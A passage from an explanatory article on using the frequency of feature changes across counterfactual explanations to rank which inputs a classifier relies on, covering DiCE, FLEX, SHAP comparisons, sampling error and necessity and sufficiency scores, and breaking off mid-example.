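# Counting feature changes across counterfactual explanations to find the inputs a model relies on

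## Counterfactual explanations and why their changes are counted

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to return another prediction. For example, a bank's model might refuse a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant on £45,000. Software can produce such explanations for almost any model by altering the input and observing the output, and it can produce dozens for a single decision. One possible way to find out which inputs a model relies on is to generate many counterfactuals, count how often each part of the input differs from the original, and rank the parts by the count.

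A classifier is a function f that assigns every input to a class, such as "grant" or "refuse". An input x is a list of d variables, called features, such as income or a word in a text. A counterfactual is a changed version c of x for which f(c) differs from f(x). If there are more than two classes, the user also specifies which class f should assign to c.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, worked through a case with data from Lending Club, a platform on which people lend to one another. They trained a model to estimate a borrower's probability of default from twelve features, and had a simulated lender refuse anyone above 23 per cent. One refused applicant had asked for $28,000. The lender would have accepted each of these altered applications:

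| Counterfactual | Loan amount | Annual income | Credit history | Monthly instalment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $16,122 lower | same | same | same |
| B | same | $9,065 higher | 92 months longer | same |
| C | same | $9,065 higher | same | $540 lower |

Every altered feature changes to its average in the data, and the others keep their values. All three rows are true of the same model and applicant.

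### The 2017 proposal and four desired properties

Much of the later work builds on Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wrote with the European Union's data protection law in view, and wanted people to be able to understand, contest or reverse an automated decision without any account of the model's internal workings. (Martens and Provost had already explained document classifiers in 2014 by finding words whose removal changed the label.) Their method searches for the c that minimises

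λ (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

Here f returns a score, y′ is the target score, and d(x, c) is the distance between the original and the changed input. The first term moves the prediction towards the target, and the second keeps c near x. The algorithm raises the weight λ until f(c) is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their median, and adding up the results. A change of a given size then adds less to the distance if the feature varies widely from person to person.

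Researchers now judge counterfactuals by several properties, of which four matter most for counting. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, gave a measure for each, along with the method behind DiCE, an open-source library that generates counterfactuals and computes change counts from them. Validity is the share of the requested examples that get the wanted prediction, with duplicates counted once. Proximity is closeness to x. Sparsity depends on how many features differ, and even slight changes count. For k counterfactuals with d features each, it is 1 minus the fraction of the kd feature values that changed. Counterfactual A changes one feature in twelve and scores about 0.92, while B and C change two each and score 0.83. Diversity applies only to a set and is the average distance between pairs of its members.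 More recent benchmarks such as *CEL* (2026) keep the first three and add plausibility, which is how well a counterfactual fits the data distribution.

These properties conflict with one another. DiCE's loss function penalises distance from x and rewards diversity, and on four datasets Mothilal and colleagues got more diverse counterfactuals with it than with simpler methods, but with lower proximity. *DiCoFlex* (2025) reports that its method did well on diversity and on proximity for continuous features but somewhat worse on sparsity, and concludes that no method optimises every criterion at once. There is also no agreed way to make these trade-offs. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), the field has no clear guidelines for using individual measures beyond a check of validity. Any set of counterfactuals therefore depends on how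 someone chose to balance these properties, and so does any count of feature changes taken from the set.

### From one counterfactual to a count

A boundary separates the inputs a classifier accepts from those it refuses, and every point across the boundary from x is a counterfactual for x. With a continuous feature such as income, there are infinitely many counterfactuals. Which one is closest to x depends on the choice of distance measure.

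Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance affected which features changed in a small neural network's counterfactuals. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and they searched for changes that would have given five students an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search made large changes to the grade-point average, in one case from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the distance they recommended, the search on the same network left the grade-point average alone for all five students and changed the exam score, plus race for the two Black students.

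They also pointed out that a single counterfactual can show that a prediction depends on a feature, but cannot show that a feature is irrelevant. If the closest counterfactual changes a student's race, then the prediction for that student depends on race, because the search penalises distance and would not otherwise have changed it. If race stays the same, the prediction may still depend on it, because a different counterfactual might have changed race. This is a serious gap for a person who wants to challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses it as the Rashomon problem, in which several different accounts fit one event, and concludes that no procedure generates a single counterfactual that suffices for contesting a decision.

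A counterfactual also depends on the input it explains. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared the $28,000 application with another refusal by the same lender. Allowing each feature to change only to its average value, they found six explanations for the first refusal and fifteen for the second, each a set of changes none of which could be left out. The only explanation on both lists was that the loan was too large. A higher income alone would have reversed the second refusal, but the first applicant would have needed another change as well. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature the same weight for everybody, so the whole difference came from the applicants' own feature values. Explanations can differ even more between applicants when a model has interactions between features. Yet Amgoud and Cooper (2026) observe in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*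 that the great majority of existing methods explain individual inputs, and that counterfactuals describing a model's overall behaviour have had far less attention.

Counting changes is an attempt to generalise from single cases. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) proposed scoring each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals that change it, first for one input and then averaged over many. They reasoned that a feature that changes more often "must be an important feature". This reasoning depends on the search penalising every change. Changing a feature that has no effect on f then only adds to the penalty, so that feature should mostly keep its original value, and a feature that changes often probably affects the prediction. Without the penalty the argument fails, because a search that changed features at random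 would change useless features as often as useful ones.

The $28,000 application shows that "must" is too strong. Five of its six explanations change income and one changes the loan amount, yet the loan amount is the only feature that reverses the refusal by itself. Two of the five income explanations are also near duplicates, differing only in whether the upper or lower end of the applicant's credit-score range changes too. It is safer to say that a feature changed in many counterfactuals *may* be one that the model relies on, and that the count needs interpreting before anyone acts on it.

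### LIME and SHAP

Most people who ask what a model relied on get attribution scores rather than counterfactuals. An attribution score credits a feature with part of the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the two dominant attribution methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. Words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, received high weights. The scores apply only near the input being explained, so a feature that matters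 there may not matter elsewhere.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the input's feature values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. Since the order can affect the result, a feature's score is its average change over all orders, or in practice over a sample of them. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the prediction for this input and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the score of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and the mean, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), so even a heavily weighted feature scores zero when its value is average.

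Amgoud and Cooper describe the contrast as one between "why" and "why not". Alice's income of $20,000 is an answer to why the lender refused her, and an income of $35,000 is an answer to why it did not accept her. The two kinds of explanation can differ even in a tiny model. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues consider a classifier that returns yes when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and an input where both features equal 1. Most of the total of 0.55 comes from x₁, so LIME and SHAP give x₁ far more credit than x₂. But the answer changes to no if the total falls by just over 0.05. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 is enough, and so is lowering x₂ to 0.49, so x₂ can reverse the decision on its own despite its small contribution.

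### Three meanings of "important"

Someone who calls a feature important may have any of three questions in mind, and the same feature can rank high on one and low on another.

A counterfactual explanation shows which input changes can flip a model's prediction, and counting the changes to each feature summarizes many such explanations. These changes describe only the model, so we can find them by running it on altered inputs, without knowing how borrowers or patients behave.

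Which inputs contribute most to the model's output? That is the question for LIME and SHAP, and a large contribution is no guarantee of any influence on the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a case with three features that each equal 1 or 0, where the score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

and the system says yes whenever the score reaches 1. With all three present the score is 22, of which SHAP credits 6 to A₁, 6 to A₂ and 10 to A₃. The top-ranked feature has no effect on the decision whatsoever. A₃ adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and by then the score has already reached 1.

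Applying SHAP to the yes-or-no decision instead of the score corrects this, giving A₁ and A₂ half the credit each and A₃ none. But a system that returns yes only when A₁ and A₂ are both present gets the same three values. Reversing the decision requires removing both features in the original system, while removing either one is enough in the other. A user can therefore tell which system made the decision from the counterfactuals, but not from the SHAP values.

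Neither kind of method can show which real-world actions would change the outcome without further assumptions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues confine their causal claims to the computer system, where anyone can change an input and watch the output, and Wachter and colleagues likewise assume no causal model of the world. Counterfactual C, for example, describes a change that no applicant could have made. It lowers the monthly instalment by $540 but leaves the loan at $28,000, even though every loan in that dataset ran for three years at 13 per cent interest, so the amount borrowed fixes the instalment. The model can still make a prediction from these numbers because it receives them as two separate features. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for describing explanation methods, therefore distinguishes an input that changes the prediction from an action that is feasible in the world.

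Even a feasible change may not produce the outcome that the counterfactual predicts. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who tries to make the change her counterfactual suggests. She assumes that an income above the stated figure would work at least as well, and that the bank's answer will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false. The model may reject an income just above the stated figure, or it may reject her because she is older when she reapplies.

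## Computing the frequency for one input, a region and a whole dataset

The fraction of counterfactuals that change a feature is its change frequency. For an input x with k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ, the local frequency of feature j is

fⱼ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[cᵢⱼ ≠ xⱼ]

where the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, printed enough counterfactuals to work the formula by hand. They trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then asked several generators for five counterfactuals per person, a generator being the algorithm that searches for counterfactuals together with all its settings. For a 41-year-old man close to the average of the data, one of DiCE's generators returned these five:

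| | Age | Relationship | Capital gain | Capital loss | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | unmarried | $2,174 | $0 | 40 |
| 1 | same | same | $89,403 | $710 | same |
| 2 | 37 | husband | $3,103 | same | 45 |
| 3 | 49 | husband | $3,103 | same | 45 |
| 4 | 48 | husband | $3,103 | same | 46 |
| 5 | 42 | husband | $3,103 | same | 50 |
| **Change frequency** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

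The other seven features never change, so they score 0. We can learn nothing about the model from four of those zeros, because the researchers had frozen marital status, race, sex and country so the generator could not change them.

For any set of counterfactuals, the change frequencies add up to the average number of features changed per counterfactual. Here the total is 3.6, because the first counterfactual changes two features and each of the others changes four. The total therefore varies between sets, and a generator that changes more features at a time produces higher frequencies overall. A frequency of 0.4 would be low for this man, but it could be the highest in a set where each counterfactual changes a single feature.

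The formula also ignores the direction and size of a change. Age goes up in three of the counterfactuals and down in one. Capital gain rises by $929 in four of them and by $87,229 in the other, and each rise adds the same amount to the score.

### The counting code in DiCE

DiCE's counting rules are in InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base*. After a search, DiCE normally sparsifies the counterfactuals by moving continuous features with small changes back towards their original values, as far as it can while keeping the desired prediction. The code counts changes in the sparsified set if there is one, and otherwise in the original search results.

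It then compares each counterfactual with the original, feature by feature, and adds 1 to a feature's tally for each difference. Any change of category counts as a difference. For continuous values, the code uses NumPy's `isclose`, which by default ignores differences below roughly one part in 100,000. On an income of £30,000, any change of more than about 30 pence counts. The code then divides each tally by the number of counterfactuals the search found for that input.

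DiCE requires at least ten counterfactuals per input to compute local scores, and a global score also requires at least ten inputs. If the user supplies counterfactuals from an earlier run, the code checks how many there are. Otherwise it checks only how many the user requested, so if the user requests ten and DiCE finds three, it still computes local scores, all of them multiples of one third.

DiCE's introductory tutorial shows the output for a random forest that also predicts income from census data. For a 29-year-old woman, ten counterfactuals give frequencies of 0.6 for type of employer, 0.6 for education, 0.5 for occupation, 0.2 for gender and 0.1 for marital status, with race, age and weekly hours at 0. The global scores, from 20 people, are:

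| Feature | Global frequency |
|---|---|
| Education | 0.705 |
| Occupation | 0.285 |
| Marital status | 0.280 |
| Type of employer | 0.230 |
| Age | 0.200 |
| Weekly hours | 0.190 |
| Race | 0.075 |
| Gender | 0.075 |

This list ranks age and weekly hours above race and gender, even though the model receives race and gender but never age or weekly hours. The tutorial's preprocessing passes only the categorical columns to the forest, and the software drops the remaining columns by default. The generator changes features at random and keeps any result that flips the prediction. The clean-up step reverses only small changes, so many useless changes survive.

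With this generator, then, a feature can have a global frequency of 0.2 without affecting the model. One way to find the noise level is to add a column that the model ignores and measure how often the generator changes it. The added column should have about as many possible values as the feature under study, since a random draw for a two-valued feature returns the original value half the time.

### Pooling and averaging

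There are two ways to combine local frequencies into a global one, and they can give different answers. Suppose that income changes in 8 of 10 counterfactuals for one person and in 1 of 5 for another. DiCE pools the counterfactuals and gets 9/15 = 0.60. Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, average the local frequencies instead, which gives (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50. For n inputs, with kₓ counterfactuals for input x, the two formulas are

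pooled: Σₓ kₓ fⱼ(x) / Σₓ kₓ

averaged: (1/n) Σₓ fⱼ(x)

Pooling gives more weight to people for whom the search found more counterfactuals, which is rarely desirable. Averaging gives everyone equal weight, but a local frequency based on one or two counterfactuals then counts as much as one based on ten. If every person has the same number of counterfactuals, the two formulas give the same result.

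They also agree in the simplest design, which uses a single counterfactual per input. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) generates the nearest counterfactual for every record in a validation set and ranks features by how often they change. Each local frequency is then 0 or 1. This takes little computation, but it does not capture other ways of flipping the same prediction.

De and colleagues use the ranking to detect when new data no longer resemble the training data. They compute the frequencies on both datasets and sort the features by their frequency in the new data. They then divide each feature's training-data frequency by log₂(i + 1), where i is its new position, and add up the results. Dividing this sum by the same sum for the original order gives 1 if the order has not changed and less if important features have moved down. Swapping two features with nearly equal frequencies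 has little effect on the result, which is useful because such swaps often happen by chance.

### What counts as a change

DiCE's tolerance of one part in 100,000 removes little more than rounding errors. For the 41-year-old man, Yuan and colleagues also ran a generator based on reinforcement learning. It set his age to 40 in four counterfactuals and to 39 in the fifth, and raised his capital gain to between $9,349 and $9,539. Both features get a frequency of 1.0, although hardly anyone would consider a year's difference in age a reason for the prediction.

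Keshtmand and colleagues deal with this by adding a threshold τⱼ for each continuous feature. A change counts only if

|cᵢⱼ − xⱼ| / range(Xⱼ) > τⱼ

where the range is the feature's maximum minus its minimum in the training data. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a model that approves or rejects loans. The applicant's credit score changed often, but not always by a large amount, so its frequency fell as the threshold rose.

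A threshold of 0.1 would be too high for the census example. Ages in that dataset run from 17 to 90, so the threshold correctly removes a change of one or two years. But capital gains run from $0 to $99,999, so it also removes a rise of about $7,000, which is only about 7 per cent of the range. Two of the five counterfactuals would then contain no counted change, even though both flip the prediction.

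Scaling by the median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues did for distance, also fails for capital gain, because most people in the data have none and the deviation is therefore zero. It is usually better to set the threshold in the feature's own units, such as five years or $1,000, and to ask someone who knows the subject what difference matters.

In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026) divide each numerical feature into overlapping ranges with everyday labels, such as "medium" for a temperature, and call a change perceptible if it alters the value's description. They applied this to a model that predicts whether a US flight will arrive more than 15 minutes late. Of nearly 19,000 counterfactuals that DiCE generated for flights with a predicted delay, 30.8 per cent contained only perceptible changes,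 and 69.1 per cent mixed perceptible changes with ones too small to alter the description. These small changes accounted for part of the frequency of several features that changed often, including some date and time features.

One should not simply discard small changes, because a small change may be what flips the prediction when an input lies close to the boundary. Bensalem and colleagues call the mixed counterfactuals potentially deceptive because readers may miss part of what the model needs. Their charts show two frequencies for every feature, one for all changes and one for perceptible changes. Reporting both is good practice with any threshold, because a large gap between them shows the reader which scores depend on the choice of threshold.

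### Regional frequencies and the FLEX results

A global frequency can hide a feature that matters only for some inputs. FLEX therefore adds a regional frequency, which is the average of the local frequencies over a group of similar inputs:

Fⱼ(R) = (1/|R|) Σₓ∈R fⱼ(x)

Keshtmand and colleagues form a region R by picking one input and adding its nearest neighbours. They measure how far apart two inputs are by the Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which the inputs differ. This suits categorical data but would work poorly with incomes, because two applicants whose incomes differ by £1 would be as far apart on that feature as two whose incomes differ by £100,000.

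The experiments used two datasets: 12,316 road accidents in Addis Ababa between 2017 and 2020, with 11 categorical features, and 4,269 loan applications, with both categorical and continuous features. A random forest classified accidents as severe or minor with 83.5 per cent accuracy on held-out data, and another classified loans with 98.1 per cent accuracy. For the global scores, Keshtmand and colleagues drew 200 inputs at random from the undesirable class (severe accidents and rejected loans) and used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each. They kept features such as the driver's age and sex fixed.

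For the accidents, 1,460 of the 2,000 counterfactuals, or 73 per cent, changed at most two features. The global scores were as follows, with the standard deviation after each mean:

| Accident feature | Change frequency | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 0.34 ± 0.24 | 3 |
| Cause of accident | 0.33 ± 0.23 | 2 |
| Type of junction | 0.29 ± 0.24 | 1 |
| Type of collision | 0.28 ± 0.22 | 6 |
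| Vehicle movement | 0.23 ± 0.22 | 4 |
| Weather | 0.22 ± 0.22 | 7 |
| Pedestrian movement | 0.22 ± 0.17 | 9 |
| Light conditions | 0.20 ± 0.21 | 5 |
| Road surface | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 8 |

The standard deviations are almost as large as the means. Driving experience might change in more than half of the counterfactuals for one accident and in hardly any for another. This variation was the main argument for looking at regions.

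The loan model gave a much clearer result:

| Loan feature | Change frequency | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.76 ± 0.24 | 1 |
| Loan term | 0.20 ± 0.18 | 2 |
| Loan amount | 0.16 ± 0.19 | 3 |
| Luxury assets | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 5 |
| Bank assets | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 8 |
| Number of dependants | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 9 |
| Annual income | 0.06 ± 0.11 | 4 |
| Commercial assets | 0.05 ± 0.12 | 7 |
| Education | 0.05 ± 0.11 | 10 |
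| Residential assets | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 6 |
| Self-employed | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 11 |

Keshtmand and colleagues describe the rankings as close to SHAP's. The published ranks give a Spearman correlation, which measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, of about 0.77 for accidents and 0.75 for loans. In the loan data, most of the agreement comes from the top three features, and the correlation among the other eight is only about 0.33. Both methods rank the same feature first for the loan model, but they disagree on whether income matters more than the number of dependants.

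The regional analysis covered only the accidents. For each of the four regions, the researchers drew one accident at random from those with a chosen property and added its four nearest neighbours with the same property. Each of these five accidents had ten counterfactuals, so a regional frequency is based on 50 counterfactuals.

For drivers with less than a year's experience, driving experience changed most often and weather came second, as with LIME. For accidents in rain, weather came first, followed by features including driving experience. For accidents in normal weather, the weather feature had little influence, and both FLEX and LIME gave the cause of the accident a high score. Road surface was among the least important features in all four regions.

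The published results for drivers with more than ten years' experience contradict one another. At different points the paper names junction type, vehicle movement, and weather together with driving experience as standing out in this region. It also lists how often each feature kept its most common original value, which makes it possible to recover several of the frequencies. All five accidents happened in normal weather, for example, and 86 per cent of the counterfactuals kept that value, so the weather changed in 14 per cent of them. That is less than the global 22 per cent. By the same calculation, the type of collision changed in 50 per cent, the junction in 44 per cent and driving experience in 42 per cent. Vehicle movement changed in at least 46 per cent, since 60 per cent of the original accidents were rollovers but only 14 per cent of the counterfactuals were. On these figures weather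 was one of the least important features for experienced drivers, and the paper's statement to the contrary is probably a mistake. (The fall in driving experience also led Keshtmand and colleagues to speculate about overconfident drivers, a causal claim that the counts cannot support by themselves.)

They compared a region with the whole dataset by computing the Pearson correlation between the region's nine frequencies and the nine global ones. The correlation was 0.35 for experienced drivers and 0.50 for inexperienced ones. They concluded that explanations depend on the region and that global patterns may not hold in a given region.

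That may be true, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. With nine features, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.50 runs from about −0.25 to 0.87. Random error in the regional frequencies also tends to lower the correlation, so five accidents drawn from anywhere in the dataset might also match the global frequencies poorly. Drawing many random groups of five would show how often their correlation is as low as the region's.

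FLEX's other claimed advantage is speed. The number of steps it takes grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas the number needed to calculate SHAP exactly with its general-purpose version grows exponentially. But FLEX's count includes only the comparison of finished counterfactuals with their originals, not the search for them. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) also computed importance scores from DiCE's counterfactuals in *CID*, and found that generating the counterfactuals tended to take most of the running time.

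### Sampling error

A change frequency is an estimate, and another run of the generator would usually give a slightly different one. If the k counterfactuals for an input were independent draws, a frequency of p would have a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/k)

For a frequency of 0.3 from ten draws, the standard error is about 0.14 and a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.11 to 0.60. Ten counterfactuals, the minimum that DiCE allows, are enough to distinguish a feature that almost always changes from one that almost never does, but too few to rank the features in between reliably.

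However, counterfactuals for one input are not independent. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random* shows why for DiCE's random search. The search makes 1,000 copies of the input, changes one random feature in each and keeps the copies that flip the prediction. It then makes another random change to the same 1,000 copies and again keeps those that flip the prediction, so a copy that succeeded in the first round can turn up again with one more change. After at least two rounds, the search stops once it has enough results and draws the requested number at random from the distinct ones. DiCE's other generators can introduce dependence differently, by rewarding counterfactuals for differing from one another. The true error may therefore be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

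For a single input, the simplest way to handle randomness in the search is to repeat the whole search with different random seeds and look at the spread of the results. Conti and colleagues did this 100 times for one patient in a diabetes dataset and one in a heart-disease dataset. In later comparisons, they averaged ten runs per patient to reduce the noise.

Requesting more counterfactuals in a single run makes the frequencies more precise but can also raise them. InterpretML's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* notes that random search changes more features per counterfactual as the number requested goes up, and the frequencies add up to the average number of changes per counterfactual.

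For a global or regional frequency, the bootstrap should resample whole inputs. Suppose there are 200 inputs with ten counterfactuals each. A bootstrap draws 200 inputs at random with replacement, takes all ten counterfactuals of each, and recomputes the frequencies. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form an interval for each feature. The repetitions also show how often one feature ranks above another, which is often what the reader wants to know. Resampling the 2,000 counterfactuals separately would treat the ten related counterfactuals of one input as if they came from ten different inputs.

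In the FLEX results, the standard deviation of 0.24 for driving experience describes how local frequencies vary between accidents. Dividing it by √200 gives a standard error of 0.017 for the mean. Treating all 2,000 counterfactuals as independent would give 0.011, which is about a third too small. With the standard error of 0.017, the mean of 0.34 has an interval from about 0.31 to 0.37. Driving experience and cause of accident, at 0.34 and 0.33, are too close to rank, but road surface clearly ranks last.

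The average frequency for a region of five inputs is far less certain. If local frequencies varied as much within a region as they do across the dataset, the standard error would be 0.24/√5, or 0.11, and a 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.3 either side of the mean. Neighbouring accidents probably vary less than that, but five inputs are too few to measure how much they vary, even with a bootstrap. The region also surrounds one randomly chosen accident, so it represents that accident's neighbourhood rather than experienced drivers in general.

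None of these procedures accounts for randomness in training the model. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used data from four online courses to compare importance scores from counterfactual explanations across five models that differed only in their random seed, and across five runs of the explanation method with different seeds. The scores varied much more between models than between runs, and for two of the courses they hardly varied between runs at all. An auditor who wants to know what one deployed model relies on can ignore the variation between models. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the data, or about models of that type, should retrain the model several times and compare the frequencies.

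### When the search fails

Some searches return fewer counterfactuals than the user asked for, or none. Yuan and colleagues requested five for each person and counted a search as successful if at least one was valid. On the census data, each of the three DiCE generators they tested succeeded for 76 per cent of people, and the generator based on reinforcement learning succeeded for 96.5 per cent. On a smaller German credit dataset, all four succeeded every time. But one DiCE generator, which picks its counterfactuals from the training data, found only four of the five requested for one applicant because too few records satisfied the constraints.

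If DiCE finds no counterfactuals for an input, it leaves that input's local scores at 0 and excludes the input from the pooled global score. A row of zeros is easy to recognise as a failed search, since a valid counterfactual must change at least one feature. Leaving such rows in can lower an average of the local scores. Partial failures are harder to notice. DiCE's random search prints a message if it finds nothing, but its code has no working warning for a search that finds, say, four of the ten requested, so users have to count the counterfactuals.

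The published FLEX algorithm divides by the number of counterfactuals requested, so scores are lower when the search finds fewer. If a search for ten finds four and all four change income, the local frequency is 0.4 instead of 1.0.

Removing the failed inputs avoids that error, but the remaining scores then describe only the inputs for which the search succeeded, which may differ from the rest, for example by lying closer to the boundary. Suppose the search finds counterfactuals for 76 per cent of people, and income has an average frequency of 0.50 among them. The average for everyone would be 0.38 if income never changed for the others and 0.62 if it always did. An analyst can report this range along with the number of failures, or run a different generator on the failed inputs and check whether the same features change.

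## What a change frequency measures: necessity, sufficiency and minimal change sets

The meaning of a change frequency of 0.5 would not be obvious even if a generator found every counterfactual for an input. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues proposed the score and based it on a theory of actual causality by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The theory concerns the causes of a single event, such as one refusal, rather than the average effect of income on refusals. Here the event is the model's prediction, and its possible causes are the input's feature values.

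### Actual causes and but-for causes

A feature value is a but-for cause of a prediction if changing that value alone would have changed the prediction. An actual cause is a broader notion. In the version that Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues use, a set of feature values is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The input has these values, and the model makes this prediction.
2. There is some setting of the other features at which the model makes the same prediction with these values and a different one once they change.
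3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause meets the second condition without any adjustment to the other features.

Their example is a model with three features that each equal 1 or 0. It returns yes when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. If all three features equal 1, the total is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the answer to no, so x₁ is a but-for cause of the yes. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves 0.5, which is still a yes, so x₂ is not a but-for cause. But if x₃ had been 0, setting x₂ to 0 would have changed the answer, so x₂ is an actual cause on this definition.

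Chockler and Halpern (2024) pointed out in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that this differs slightly from Halpern's definition, which allows us to hold other features at their actual values but not at imagined ones. They attribute the difference to an oversight. It does not affect the scores below, which rely on but-for causes, but it does change the analysis of the example. Since x₃ was in fact 1, x₂ is not an actual cause by itself. The actual cause is x₂ and x₃ together, because setting both to 0 lowers the total to 0.4.

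The pair x₂ and x₃ is a minimal change set because changing both features flips the prediction, but making only one of those changes does not. If every feature has two values and no feature affects another, Halpern's actual causes are exactly the minimal change sets, and a but-for cause is a minimal change set with one member. So if a generator returned only minimal change sets, any feature with a frequency above zero would be part of an actual cause. But a high or low frequency has no defined meaning in Halpern's theory.

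### The necessity and sufficiency scores

To measure degrees of causation, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues take two probabilities from Halpern's work. For a feature j with value a and a prediction y*, they are

α = Pr(xⱼ = a is a cause of y* | xⱼ = a, y = y*)

β = Pr(y = y* | xⱼ ← a)

where the arrow means that we set the feature to a, whatever value it had before. Among inputs that have this value and this prediction, α is the share in which the value is a cause. β is the share of all inputs that get the prediction once we set the feature to a.

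In the three-feature model, suppose all eight possible inputs are equally likely. Three of them get a yes: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The value x₁ = 1 is a but-for cause in all three, so its α is 1. The value x₂ = 1 occurs in two of them and is a but-for cause only where x₃ is 0, so its α is 0.5. Setting x₁ to 1 does not guarantee a yes, because only three of the four combinations of the other features give one, so its β is 0.75. Setting x₂ to 1 gives a yes for two of the four combinations, so its β is 0.5.

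With counterfactuals, one can estimate a version of α for a given input by changing feature j alone and recording how often the prediction flips. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues do this by restricting the generator. If they request k counterfactuals for each of N inputs, the scores are

necessityⱼ = (distinct valid counterfactuals found when only j may change) / kN

sufficiencyⱼ = (distinct valid counterfactuals found when every feature may change − those found when every feature except j may change) / kN

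Suppose a generator is asked for 1,000 counterfactuals and finds 950 when every feature can change, and 800 when income is held fixed. The sufficiency score of income is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Subtracting from 0.95 rather than from 1 excludes the 50 counterfactuals that the generator could not find even with every feature free to change.

The necessity score can be too low for yes-or-no features when k, the number of counterfactuals requested per input, is greater than 1. Such a feature has only one alternative value, so changing it alone can produce only one distinct counterfactual per input, and its score cannot exceed 1/k. If we request four, the feature scores at most 0.25 even if changing it alone flips every prediction, while income could score 1. Requesting one counterfactual per input avoids the problem.

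The word "necessary" can also mislead. A salary of £30,000 is necessary for a refusal if a different salary would have prevented the refusal, but the applicant may still be able to get the loan without earning more.

Other researchers define necessity and sufficiency differently. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features necessary if randomising it brings the model's average output back to its baseline, which can happen without the prediction flipping. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), Watson, Gultchin and colleagues object that the scores above assume mutually independent features, and propose their own definitions.

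### Why "often changed" does not mean "necessary"

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues present the step from α to the change frequency as an intuition and do not derive it. The two quantities are conditional probabilities that run in opposite directions:

necessity: Pr(the prediction flips | only feature j changes)

change frequency: Pr(feature j has changed | the prediction has flipped)

Watson and colleagues define the probability that a factor is sufficient for an outcome as Pr(outcome | factor), and the probability that it is necessary as Pr(factor | outcome). They compare the two to the precision and recall of a classifier. If the factor is "income has changed" and the outcome is "the model approves", the change frequency estimates how necessary a change of income is for approval, not how necessary the present income was for the refusal. This reading holds only if the counterfactuals are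 a fair sample of the altered applications that the model would approve, which a search that favours small changes does not provide.

The change frequency equals the *sufficiency* score when the generator finds all K of an input's valid counterfactuals. Freezing feature j then removes exactly the counterfactuals that change j, so the sufficiency score is the share of the K that change j. In practice, the generator looks for only k counterfactuals, where k is much smaller than K, and it can often still find k with j frozen. The sufficiency score is then close to 0, however often j changes when it is free.

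A small classifier from Amgoud and Cooper shows how the frequency and the necessity score can differ. It recommends an outing with a friend based on the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). It recommends the beach in hot weather, the mountain for a climber in mild weather or a skier in freezing weather, and the cinema otherwise.

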